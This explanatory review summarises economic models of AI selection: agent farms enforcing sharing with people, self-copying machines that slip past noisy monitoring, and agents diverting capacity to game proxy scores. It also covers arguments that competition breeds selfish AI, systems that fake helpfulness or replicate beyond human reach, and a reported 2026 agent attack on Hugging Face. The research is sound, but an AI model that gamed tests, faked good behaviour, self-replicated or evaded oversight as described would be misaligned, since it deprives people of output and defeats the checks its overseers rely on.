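Strategy-stealing assumes that people still own something and can direct the agents that work for them. Chassang (2026) drops this assumption in *Interactive Alignment*. In his model, AI agents make all the decisions about production, and people receive only what the agents choose to send them. By contrast, humans remain in charge in a related model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes.

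Chassang, an economist at Princeton, describes farms that grow either barley or hops and need both to make beer. A set of principles, which he calls a constitution, guides each farm's decisions. Each round has three stages:

1. Planting. Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed, which determine the size of its crop.
2. Trading. A random draw pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each sees the other's principles and decides whether to trade. If either refuses, neither makes any beer.
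3. Expansion. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to people and invests the rest. Some farms die, and the surviving farms compete to take over their places. A farm's chance of winning each place is proportional to the beer it invested.

A farm that wins a place sets up a new farm there that follows the same principles. Principles therefore spread through investment, as practices do when firms grow by reinvesting their retained earnings.

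#### Why sharing alone fails

Suppose 99 farms send half their beer to people and one sends nothing. Each farm makes one unit of beer and trades with anyone. The selfish farm invests twice as much as each of the others, so it is twice as likely as any one of them to win a vacant place. With 40 farms dying each round, as in Chassang's simulations, selfish farms would outnumber the sharers after about 15 rounds if they multiplied at their expected rate.

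The sharers can stop this by refusing to trade with farms that do not share. A lone selfish farm then finds no partner, makes no beer and cannot expand. This works only while the sharers keep refusing. As long as everyone shares, a farm that shares but would trade with anyone does as well as the others, because there is nobody to refuse. Such farms can become common by chance, and selfish farms can then trade with them and spread.

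Adding a rule to trade only with farms that refuse selfish partners does not solve the problem. Farms that accept selfish partners would then lose trade, but nothing would stop farms from dropping the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite sequence of such rules can collapse, starting with the last, because a farm can drop the last rule without losing a trading partner.

#### A rule that protects itself

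Chassang ends the chain with a recursive rule, under which farms trade only with partners whose principles, including this rule, are at least as demanding as their own. A farm that weakens any of its principles loses all its partners except other farms that have also deviated. Chassang proves that a population of farms following this rule is evolutionarily stable.

The protection fails against more than a few selfish farms at once. Recursive enforcers refuse selfish farms, so each type can trade only with its own kind. If u is the selfish proportion of the population and s is the share of beer that enforcers send to people, a selfish farm invests u on average and an enforcer invests

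(1 − s)(1 − u).

If enforcers send half their beer to people, selfish farms outgrow them once more than a third of the population is selfish. When enforcers are a minority, they grow more slowly both because they give away beer and because they turn away most of their potential partners.

Random changes in a small population will eventually produce enough selfish farms to cross this threshold. Chassang calculated how often a single newcomer of each type takes over when farms die and are replaced one at a time. With ten farms and half the beer going to people, a selfish newcomer takes over a population of enforcers about once in 38 attempts. An enforcer takes over a selfish population about once in 19,700. If newcomers of both types are equally likely and very rare, the population consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

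Asking less of the enforcers helps only in small populations. If they send just 10% of their beer to people, the figure is about 28% with ten farms but 0.003% with a hundred. Chassang considers equal rates of change optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to recover it exactly.

#### Enforcing only in a majority

His solution is the pragmatic enforcer, a farm that applies its principles only when enough others share them. In one of his numerical versions, pragmatic enforcers trade with everyone when they make up less than half the population. From 50% they refuse to trade with other types but still keep all their beer. They start sending beer to people at 85%, and the amount rises steadily to half of their beer at 95%.

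The table shows how much beer an average farm invests when enforcers compete with selfish farms.

| Selfish farms in the population | Recursive enforcer | Selfish farm facing recursive enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish farm facing pragmatic enforcers | Beer pragmatic enforcers send to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 25% |
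| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Pragmatic enforcers never invest less than selfish farms. When they are a minority, they do as well as the selfish farms, so their numbers change only by chance. If chance gives them a majority, they stop trading with the selfish farms and do better than them. Chassang proves that, if their thresholds are high enough and changes are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time.

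Like the agent that reinvests for 50 years, pragmatic enforcers survive by suspending the spending that would ruin them. People lose out in every setback, because they receive nothing from these farms until at least 85% of the population is pragmatic again. The proof gives no limit on how long people can go without output in a single setback.

### The simulations

Chassang tested the idea with farms run by OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. All the farms in a run started with the same principles, which always included sending at least half of the beer to people. The enforcers also refused partners that did not commit to sending at least 40%. The recursive enforcers did the same and also refused partners that were not selective themselves.

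Each farm could keep up to ten principles. These were also its only memory, so it had to use them to remember which seeds grew well. After each round, a farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch. The model then revised all the farm's principles based on the last round. Forty farms died each round, and the farms that replaced them inherited the principles of the farms that had won their places.

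The pragmatic enforcers followed a milder version of the theory. They sent 30% of their beer to people even when their partner made no commitment to share. They also received the average share of beer that all farms had sent to people in the previous round. When that average was below 40%, they accepted any partner that sent people any beer.

The table gives averages over ten runs for each set of principles.

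| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuse farms that do not share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The groups ranked in the order the theory predicts, but the share sent to people fell throughout under every set of principles. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6% for the three groups without pragmatic enforcement. The pragmatic group's share stayed higher at every point. Few farms became openly selfish, but their commitments to people grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by advice about seeds and growth.

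Under recursive enforcement, people received a larger share of the beer, but the farms refused so many trades that they made 17% less of it than farms that simply refused non-sharers. People ended up with almost the same amount under both rules. Refusals were still common at the end of the runs, when sharing had nearly disappeared, so the rule was still reducing output after it had mostly stopped helping people.

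Pragmatic enforcement sent people about 25% more beer than either of the other two kinds. With ten runs each, the p-values for these differences were about 5%, so the evidence is only suggestive. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking over ten runs. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang ran each set of principles only once under each of two rewriting methods. Pragmatic enforcement ranked first under both methods, but the order of the other two differed.

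The simulations do not separate the effect of selection from that of careless rewriting. A principle that occupies one of ten slots has a 2.5% chance per round of being rewritten from scratch, so it has about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds without one. Sharing might therefore have declined even if generosity had put farms at no disadvantage. A run in which vacant places went to farms at random would show how much sharing declines without selection, like the neutral market in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

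Redundancy may also explain some of the pragmatic enforcers' advantage. Three of their five principles mention people, compared with one of the plain sharers' two, so a single rewrite is less likely to remove all of their reminders to share.

### Whether agents can see each other's principles

Enforcement in the model works only if farms can see their partners' principles before they trade. If a selfish farm could display the principles of a sharer, every enforcer would trade with it. It would then invest twice as much beer as they did and spread as it does among plain sharers. The language-model bidders that lied about their costs and delivery times in the contract experiments had a similar reason to misrepresent themselves.

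In the simulations, a farm shows its partner text that comes from the text governing its decisions, so it cannot lie about its principles. Commercial agents offer no such guarantee. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes much about the constitution of its Claude models, but that outsiders would struggle to check whether the model applies it to each important decision. A full check might also expose a company's trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their past choices, which would require reliable records.

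The model also assumes that principles spread when successful farms expand. Chassang compares this with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents shared techniques and goals on a message board, and the published investigations do not suggest that they made full copies of themselves. Later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of how the test scored them. If principles spread this way, refusing to trade with a selfish agent may not stop others from adopting its principles.

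Refusing to trade also works only if agents need each other. Chassang acknowledges that his mechanism cannot succeed if production becomes highly concentrated. A farm that grew both barley and hops could brew its own beer, so it would lose nothing if every other farm refused to trade with it.

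## Machines that build machines: can prices contain self-promotion?

Chassang's farms protected people by refusing to trade with selfish farms. Prices might protect people without such refusals. If a machine wastes resources, its owner earns less, and other firms have a reason not to buy machines like it. Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes asked whether this is enough to limit machines that spend too much of their output on copying themselves.

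Whether prices can contain self-promotion depends on what buyers can see, according to *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). If buyers know exactly how each machine's software behaves, prices can keep self-promoting machines rare. If buyers see only a slightly noisy signal, an economy that serves people well is open to invasion, and the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing. Ely repeated this conclusion in the abstract of a June 2025 lecture (OxTalks, 2025).

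### An economy of self-copying machines

In the model, hardware and electricity together produce output, which can become either consumption goods for people or new hardware. Hardware wears out after one round of production. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

As an invented example, suppose H machines and E units of electricity produce 4HE / (H + E) units of output, and the economy has 1,000 units of electricity.

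| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,333 | 500 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

People do best with 1,000 machines. Each then makes two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people.

In Ely and Szentes's model, the software in each machine sets a number, h. The machine puts its first h units of output into copies of itself and the rest into consumption goods. A machine with an h of 1 replaces itself exactly. A machine with an h of 1.5 that produces two units makes one and a half copies and leaves half a unit for people. Every copy has the same h as its parent. The firm that owns a machine cannot change its software and decides only how much electricity to give it. Robots that build robots would fit this description, and Ely and Szentes also mention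 the use of AI to train AI.

Suppose a copying error produces a few deviant machines with a different h. Standard machines each leave one descendant per generation, so a deviant spreads if its growth factor, the number of descendants it leaves per generation, is above 1. The economy is evolutionarily stable if no deviant can spread.

### When buyers can read the software

If software is transparent, each type of machine has its own price. In the example, a standard machine and a unit of electricity each sell for 1. A firm that buys one of each makes a copy of the machine and a unit of consumption goods, sells each for 1, and breaks even.

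Suppose a machine with an h of 1.5 also sells for 1. A firm that uses it sells 1.5 copies and half a unit of goods, which still brings in 2. The firm has no reason to give it less electricity, so the number of these machines grows by half in every generation. The price stays at 1 only because the next buyer also expects to sell copies for 1.

If the price of such machines is zero, the firm gets the machine for free but can't sell its copies. It would earn 0.5 from goods and pay 1 for electricity, so it leaves the machine switched off. Ely and Szentes use this to prove that the efficient economy can be stable. They set a price of 1 for every machine with an h of 1 or less and a price of zero for the others, so a firm loses money by running any machine that makes more than one copy.

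The paper's introduction says that market forces drive down the prices of self-promoting machines, but the proof shows only that low prices for these machines are consistent with equilibrium. A price of 1 for every type is also consistent with equilibrium, and at those prices deviants spread. Nobody trades deviant machines in equilibrium, so supply and demand do not determine their prices. Transparency allows prices to contain self-promotion, but only if buyers expect other buyers to shun the copies.

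### When every machine looks the same

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity. A machine with an h of 1.5 then leaves 1.5 copies per generation. Starting at one in a million, such machines would match the standard ones in number after about 34 generations if nothing slowed them down.

Ely and Szentes find one other equilibrium, which is the stable one. In the example it has 3,000 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity. Their software would make as many copies as it could, but each machine has enough power for only one. A newcomer has the same limit, whatever its h, so it cannot outgrow the others. Even a machine with the efficient software would make one copy, leave nothing for people and stay as rare as it began. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero.

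The theorem compares these two economies but doesn't trace a path between them. The change may be gradual, with each version of the machine giving way to a slightly more self-promoting one and people losing a little each time. Ely and Szentes note that free disposal of unwanted machines would not substantively change their analysis. In the example, if firms could scrap surplus machines at no cost, people would still receive about 990 units when every machine had an h of 1.01, 601 at an h of 1.5, 343 at 2 and 72 at 3.

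### When buyers see a noisy signal

Ely and Szentes regard the case between these extremes as the realistic one. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a signal of how many machines the seller's own machine produced. The signal equals the true number plus random noise that never exceeds a fixed value a.

In the efficient economy every machine makes one copy, so a standard machine's signal lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers treat every machine in that range as standard. A signal above 1 + a reveals a deviant. Ely and Szentes assume the harshest punishment, in which buyers destroy all of the deviant's copies.

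A deviant with a given h makes h copies, and they survive if the noise is no more than 1 + a − h. If G(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, the deviant's growth factor is at least

h × G(1 + a − h).

At h = 1 this equals 1, because the noise never exceeds a. As h rises, the expression changes at the rate

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the noise, which measures how likely values near a given point are. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous. It is zero above a, so it must also fall to zero at a. At h = 1 the rate of change is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and a machine with an h slightly above 1 has a growth factor above 1.

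A machine that makes 1% more copies than it should becomes 1% more numerous, but its risk of detection depends on the thin upper tail of the noise. Halving the deviation halves the gain, but it cuts the risk to about a quarter if the noise's probability density falls linearly to zero in that tail.

Triangular noise, which is most likely to be near zero and tapers off evenly on both sides, has this property. If the largest value of the noise is a, the chance of detecting a deviant that makes 1 + d copies is d² / (2a²), as long as d is no greater than a. The table uses a = 0.1.

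| Copies per machine (h) | Chance that the signal exposes it | Minimum growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 0.095% |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 0.374% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 0.495% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |

Machines with an h of 1.01 increase in number by at least 0.495% a generation. At that rate their numbers multiply by about 140 in 1,000 generations, as long as deviants remain too rare to affect prices. Greedier machines might survive despite the negative figures, because in practice buyers might not destroy every copy that fails the test.

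Ely and Szentes stress that better monitoring does not remove the problem, however precise it becomes. But cutting the largest error tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, makes the invasion take about 100 times as long. The deviant with the best guaranteed growth then has an h of about 1.0001 and gains at least 0.005% a generation, so the same 140-fold increase takes about 100,000 generations. If firms replaced their machines every month, that would be more than 8,000 years, compared with 83 years under the less accurate monitoring.

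### How much depends on the shape of the noise

The proof needs large errors to become vanishingly rare near the maximum. Ely and Szentes do not work through noise without this property, but their formula shows what happens to the argument. Suppose the noise is uniform, so that every error between −a and a is equally likely. A deviant that makes 1 + d copies then has a chance of d / (2a) of detection, which is in proportion to its gain. The lower bound on its growth factor becomes

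(1 + d) × (1 − d / (2a)).

If a is below one half, this bound is less than 1 for every deviant. With a at 0.1, for example, a machine with an h of 1.01 has a 5% chance of detection, and the bound is 0.96. The proof of instability therefore fails, but the efficient economy could still be unstable, because the bound assumes the harshest treatment of deviants. Whether deviants spread would depend on what buyers pay for a machine with a suspicious signal, which the model does not specify.

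Unbounded noise causes the opposite problem. If the errors follow a bell curve, a standard machine could produce any signal. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.001 and a deviant makes 1.5 copies. Its signal is about 500 standard deviations from normal, but buyers in the model still pay the full price because they are certain that every machine is standard. A buyer who allowed even a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a deviant would refuse to buy.

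Small deviations would survive such suspicion. With the triangular noise above, a signal of 1.095 is three times as likely to come from a machine with an h of 1.01 as from a standard one. If one machine in a million is deviant, a buyer who sees that signal should put the chance that the machine is deviant at three in a million, which is too low to affect the price. If a tenth of all machines are deviant, the same signal should raise the buyer's estimate to 25%, and the price should fall. Deviants might then settle at a minority share. Ely and Szentes examine only economies in which all machines are alike, so their theorem shows that deviants can begin to spread, but not how common they would become.

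### Copying, records and electricity

Exact copying matters as much as the noise. For a deviant with a 0.495% advantage to spread, its descendants must keep that advantage for hundreds of generations. If one copy in a hundred reverted to standard software, the guaranteed growth factor would fall to about 0.995. New errors could keep producing deviants, but the bound would no longer show that any line of them spreads.

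Exact copying also gives buyers a test that the model leaves out. A firm can check that a program matches an approved original without understanding it, because a computer can compare the two files bit by bit. That comparison would catch any copying error, however little it changed the machine's output. It would not help if each machine designed its successor, since there would be no original to match. But a designed successor may promote itself more or less than its parent did, and then small advantages need not accumulate.

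The model gives buyers one signal per machine and no history, but buyers might also keep records. With triangular noise and a at 0.1, the average signal along a family line with an h of 1.01 would typically be two standard errors above normal after about 67 generations, when the line had grown by at least 39%. A line with an h of 1.001 would need about 6,700 generations, and would have grown at least 560-fold by then. Ely and Szentes's point that small deviations are the dangerous ones therefore still holds when buyers track family lines. Buyers who could pool the signals of all machines running the same software would detect the deviation much sooner.

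People in the model control only electricity, which Ely and Szentes call a best case because people can then unplug any machine. But households sell their whole supply at any price. In the equilibrium without consumption, the price has to be zero, since a firm that paid anything for power and produced only a replacement for its machine would make a loss. If households could also use electricity to heat their homes, they would do that rather than give it away, and this equilibrium would not exist. The efficient economy would still be open to invasion, so the model would have no stable equilibrium of the kind that Ely and Szentes study.

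*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about the paper's first draft in October 2023, proposed other changes. One was to drop the assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would probably limit a large population of deviants more than the handful the theorem concerns, because a handful has almost no effect on total costs.

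Marginal Revolution also suggested richer contracts between people and machines. In the model, a machine's h is a fixed number, so no payment could change what the machine does. But a contract could still apply to the firm that sells it. That firm presumably knows how many copies it has sold, and if it had to compensate buyers for deviant machines, it would have a reason to check for them. If a machine responds to rewards, prices can change its behaviour directly.

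### Prices that restrain an agent

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, studies machines of this responsive kind. He keeps the agents' aims fixed, so no type of agent spreads at another's expense. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns what Pinter calls a proxy score. A coding agent, for instance, might spend its capacity on passing performance tests without producing the software its owner wanted.

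The agent values both the firm's expected profit and the score. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before, so the agent diverts capacity until it values the profit lost from another unit as much as the score gained.

When all agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers at the current wage, because workers need useful AI services to be productive. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until all of them have jobs again. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Pinter calls this the price-discipline channel.

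In Pinter's main example, labour receives 40% of output, and a 1% increase in useful AI work raises output by 0.2%. If agents diverted half of all capacity, output and wages would both fall by about 13%. The profit from one more unit of useful work would rise by 74%, compared with 59% if wages had stayed the same.

The restraint works only because the agent cares about profit as well as its score, for instance because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. But an agent need not be perfectly aligned with its owner to behave well. In the same example, if agents put a weight of at most 0.020 on the score, there is an equilibrium in which they divert nothing, although they would like a higher score. They are like an employer who would rather discriminate but finds it too expensive.

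### When diversion puts everyone at risk

Pinter then assumes that diversion can also harm other firms. He gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents affecting systems outside the company that ran them. In his model, a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. A coding agent, for example, has already passed its test when the loss occurs.

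Each agent is too small to affect the chance of a shared loss, so it takes that chance as given. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect their firms to keep less profit, so useful work is worth less to them and they divert more. This weakens price discipline and can make expectations self-fulfilling. The model can have several equilibria when the chance of a shared loss depends on diversion, but has only one when that chance is constant.

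Pinter's main example has three. To make the feedback strong, he assumes that a shared loss destroys 99% of output. The diversion levels in the table are his, and the other columns follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a shared loss | Output before any loss, relative to no diversion | Share of output people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 18% |
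| 87% | 99% | 66% | 2% |

An economy with 35% diversion would be unlikely to stay there. If agents expected slightly more, they would divert more still, and if they expected slightly less, diversion would fall towards 3%. Only the low and high equilibria attract nearby expectations, though Pinter doesn't model how agents form expectations over time. Two economies with identical firms and agents could therefore end up with very different levels of diversion.

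Selection could make matters worse if it acted on the agents' aims, as it does in the model of Ely and Szentes. In Pinter's example the weight on the score is 0.023. If agents with higher weights gradually spread, diversion in the low equilibrium would rise to about 16% of capacity as the weight reached 0.0272. Beyond that point the low equilibrium no longer exists, and diversion would jump to about 90%. If agents then continued to expect heavy diversion, the weight would have to fall below about 0.0167 to bring diversion back down.

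### Investment, checking and concentration

Prices can also encourage firms to install too much AI capacity, because each investor ignores how its own purchase affects wages and the shared risk. If all firms expand together, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents divert more of the new capacity. Pinter shows that in a one-industry economy, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off, provided that agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong.

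With two industries, expansion can have the opposite effect. Suppose a final product needs both software and devices. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so agents at software firms return to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the second industry slightly reduces total diversion and raises welfare. He also tried 27 combinations of the weights agents place on their scores. A small expansion of the second industry raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, higher production was worth more than the extra risk. The result disappears when consumers can easily replace one product with the other.

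Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests that make success harder to fake. Pinter finds that more checking reduces diversion but also raises wages when every firm does it, which makes useful work less profitable. Extra checking alone therefore doesn't always make people better off. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does make them better off, because it reduces the shared risk while leaving useful output almost unchanged.

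One company may run the agents of many firms. Such a company would take into account that diversion lowers the wages its client firms pay, which makes diversion less costly, and that diversion increases the risk to all its clients. In the example with three equilibria, at 3% diversion, Pinter's formula makes the risk effect about 35 times as strong as the wage effect, so concentrating control in one company would reduce diversion.

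### Asking language models for the numbers

Whether an economy is near the dangerous region depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to estimate them for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model answered three times. An event counted as a shared loss if it destroyed at least 5% of total output.

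| Quantity | Range of the 12 central estimates |
|---|---|
| Capacity that agents would divert if there were no shared risk | 1% to 6.5% |
| Chance of a shared loss in a year if agents diverted 10% of capacity | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income that people would keep after a shared loss | 80% to 90% |

Every set of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, in which diversion was between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the chance of shared loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

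These figures are weak evidence about real firms. The low level of diversion is largely an input to Pinter's calculation, supplied by language models. The models were also judging systems much like themselves, and nobody observed any firm. Pinter could not verify the exact versions or settings of the models that answered. He chose other quantities himself, such as how quickly the score loses its appeal as diversion rises.

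The language models' pessimistic estimates also varied widely, from 8% to 30% for the chance of a shared loss and from 25% to 60% for retained income. All 36 scenarios the models described had a single equilibrium, but in two of them the chance of a shared loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter also got three equilibria by combining values from one model's ranges, although no model had proposed that combination.

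The central estimates reverse what Pinter's formula implies about concentration. They put the risk so low that a controller serving many firms would care more about the wages those firms pay, and would therefore divert more capacity than separate agents would.

They also make a sudden jump in diversion unlikely, even if selection were changing the agents' aims. Pinter's condition for a single equilibrium depends on how sensitive the shared risk is to diversion and on the share that a loss destroys, but not on how much weight agents put on their scores. With the most worrying of the 12 central estimates, the product of that sensitivity and the share destroyed would have to be about 50 times larger for the condition to fail. As long as the condition holds, agents that came to care more about their scores would divert more capacity, but only gradually.

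## Can customers and human support keep human-serving agents in business?

Pinter's agents hold back from diverting capacity because it costs their firms money, and the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model avoid a machine only when they expect to lose money on it. Nobody in either model chooses an AI system because it treats people well. Real customers sometimes do, and people also decide which systems to repair after a failure. These choices might keep human-serving agents in business, even though rivals that give nothing away can reinvest more.

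### The argument that competition favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will favour AI systems that look after themselves at people's expense. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reject his conclusion but set out the steps of his argument:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems inherit features of earlier ones, because developers keep and copy them.
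3. Some systems spread more than others because of the features they have.
4. Natural selection takes place wherever these conditions hold, in software as much as in animals.
5. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour.
6. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that far surpass people.

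Hendrycks concludes that the most selfish and ruthless AI systems will survive, multiply and eventually dominate people. He expects this to happen fast because software reproduces much more quickly than any organism.

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who proposed them in 1970. They match the conditions for market selection, and commercial AI plausibly meets all of them. It is harder to say whether market selection produces selfishness the way natural selection does.

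### Breeders and buyers

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so aggression is a disadvantage. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind, with nobody choosing the winners. Developers currently choose which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and customers choose which to buy. If they want systems that follow instructions, a system that pursues its own ends will lose out.

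Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from biological evolution because developers borrow improvements from rival product lines and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Small differences therefore have less chance to build up within a single line of descent.

Breeders don't always want gentle animals, however. Some have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI systems that kill most effectively. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

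Customers reward an agent for the service they receive themselves, so they may not support its service to other people. Suppose a tutoring agent has 100 pupils who each pay £20 a month, and it spends £300 of its monthly income on free lessons for children who cannot pay. It recovers that cost only if its paying pupils accept a price of £23 or if the free lessons bring in enough new business. Pupils who care only about their own lessons will move to an equally good tutor that charges £20.

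Customers can also reward conduct that harms other people. A company that buys a sales agent wants sales. In El and Zou's experiment, the models that won over more of the audience also misrepresented the products slightly more often.

### When systems can fake good behaviour

A capable system might work out what people are selecting for and behave well only while they are watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to deceive people for selfish reasons, so this objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to explain. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

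But selfishness could have another source, since some researchers expect almost any goal to give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside. Faking can also spread without deliberate deception, as Lo and Zhao show with a model in which people restrict the growth of systems they judge to be selfish.

In their example, people misjudge 10% of the selfish and helpful systems. Helping lowers a system's growth by 10%. A selfish system can instead give up 15% of its growth to always look helpful, or 20% to replicate where people cannot reach it. The table gives each type's growth relative to a selfish system that nobody restricts.

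| Growth lost by a system judged selfish | Openly selfish | Helpful | Faking help | Beyond human reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty makes open selfishness worthwhile. Because people sometimes misjudge helpful systems, a heavier penalty harms them so much that systems that fake helpfulness overtake them.

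Better judgement would solve this problem. Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that if people misjudged only 1% of systems, helpful systems would grow fastest at any penalty above about 10%. But if faking helpfulness cost 5% instead of 15%, no penalty would put helpful systems ahead of the fakers. Selecting for good behaviour therefore works only if looking helpful is harder than being helpful.

### Systems that reproduce without people

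Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Such systems would compete for computing time and money, and the ones best at surviving would spread. They think this could gravely endanger human societies. They add that selection might still not be blind, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. This is little reassurance for people, since the system would plan them for its own purposes.

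In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in PNAS. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the environment. In an announcement by HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Steels called the speed at which AI could evolve "deeply alarming", because systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed rather than wait for useful mutations. The three recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

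Boudry replied in the same journal in July with *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*. The two papers partly agree, although the blog prior probability presents them as opposing answers in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* Müller and his colleagues accept that the kind of control a breeder has makes catastrophe less likely, according to the technology site Stuff, which adds that a system could always escape. Boudry and Friederich had already treated control over reproduction as the dividing line. So both sides can agree on what would make AI evolution dangerous while disagreeing about how close it is.

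An AI agent could also leave human control gradually, without escaping. Suppose its owner lets it run as a company that sells services and buys its own computing power. Customers still decide how much it earns, but nobody reviews each decision to expand. Selection would then favor agents that please customers and reinvest as much of their revenue as possible.

### Competition among providers with the wrong aims

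Customers may do well even if no provider wants exactly what they want. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a user who seeks advice from several AI providers, each of which tries to influence what she does. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers good treatment to bad but also favours its sponsor's drug.

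Suppose half the patients need drug A and the other half need drug B. The providers know which drug a patient needs, but the doctor does not. The table shows how much the doctor and each provider value each outcome.

| Outcome | Doctor | Provider that favours A | Provider that favours B | Average of the providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
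| Patient needs B, gets A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |

Neither provider shares the doctor's aims, but their biases cancel, so the average of their aims matches hers exactly. If the provider that favours A had no competitor, it would recommend A to everyone and the doctor would be right half the time. The other provider could get her to switch by giving advice that was right slightly more often, while still recommending B to most patients. The first provider would rather improve its own advice than see her prescribe so much B. Each keeps improving on the other's advice until the advice is always right.

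The general condition allows for unequal weights and imperfect matches. Let u be the user's value for an outcome and U₁ to Uₖ the values of k providers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c such that, for everything the user might do in every state of the world,

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

ε measures how far the best mixture of the providers' interests is from the user's interest. In one version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tests them all and uses only the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its answers alone, she does at most 2ε worse than with a provider that shared her aims completely.

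The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than that, so that she would gain more than 2ε from the answers a perfectly aligned provider would give. Any provider could switch to those answers, and she would then choose that provider. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so no weighted mixture of their interests gains either. But one mixture is always within ε of her interest, so if she gains more than 2ε, that mixture must gain too.

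In a second version, the user can consult every provider before she acts, and the same guarantee holds if a perfectly aligned provider could teach her which action is best.

### What a mixture cannot cancel

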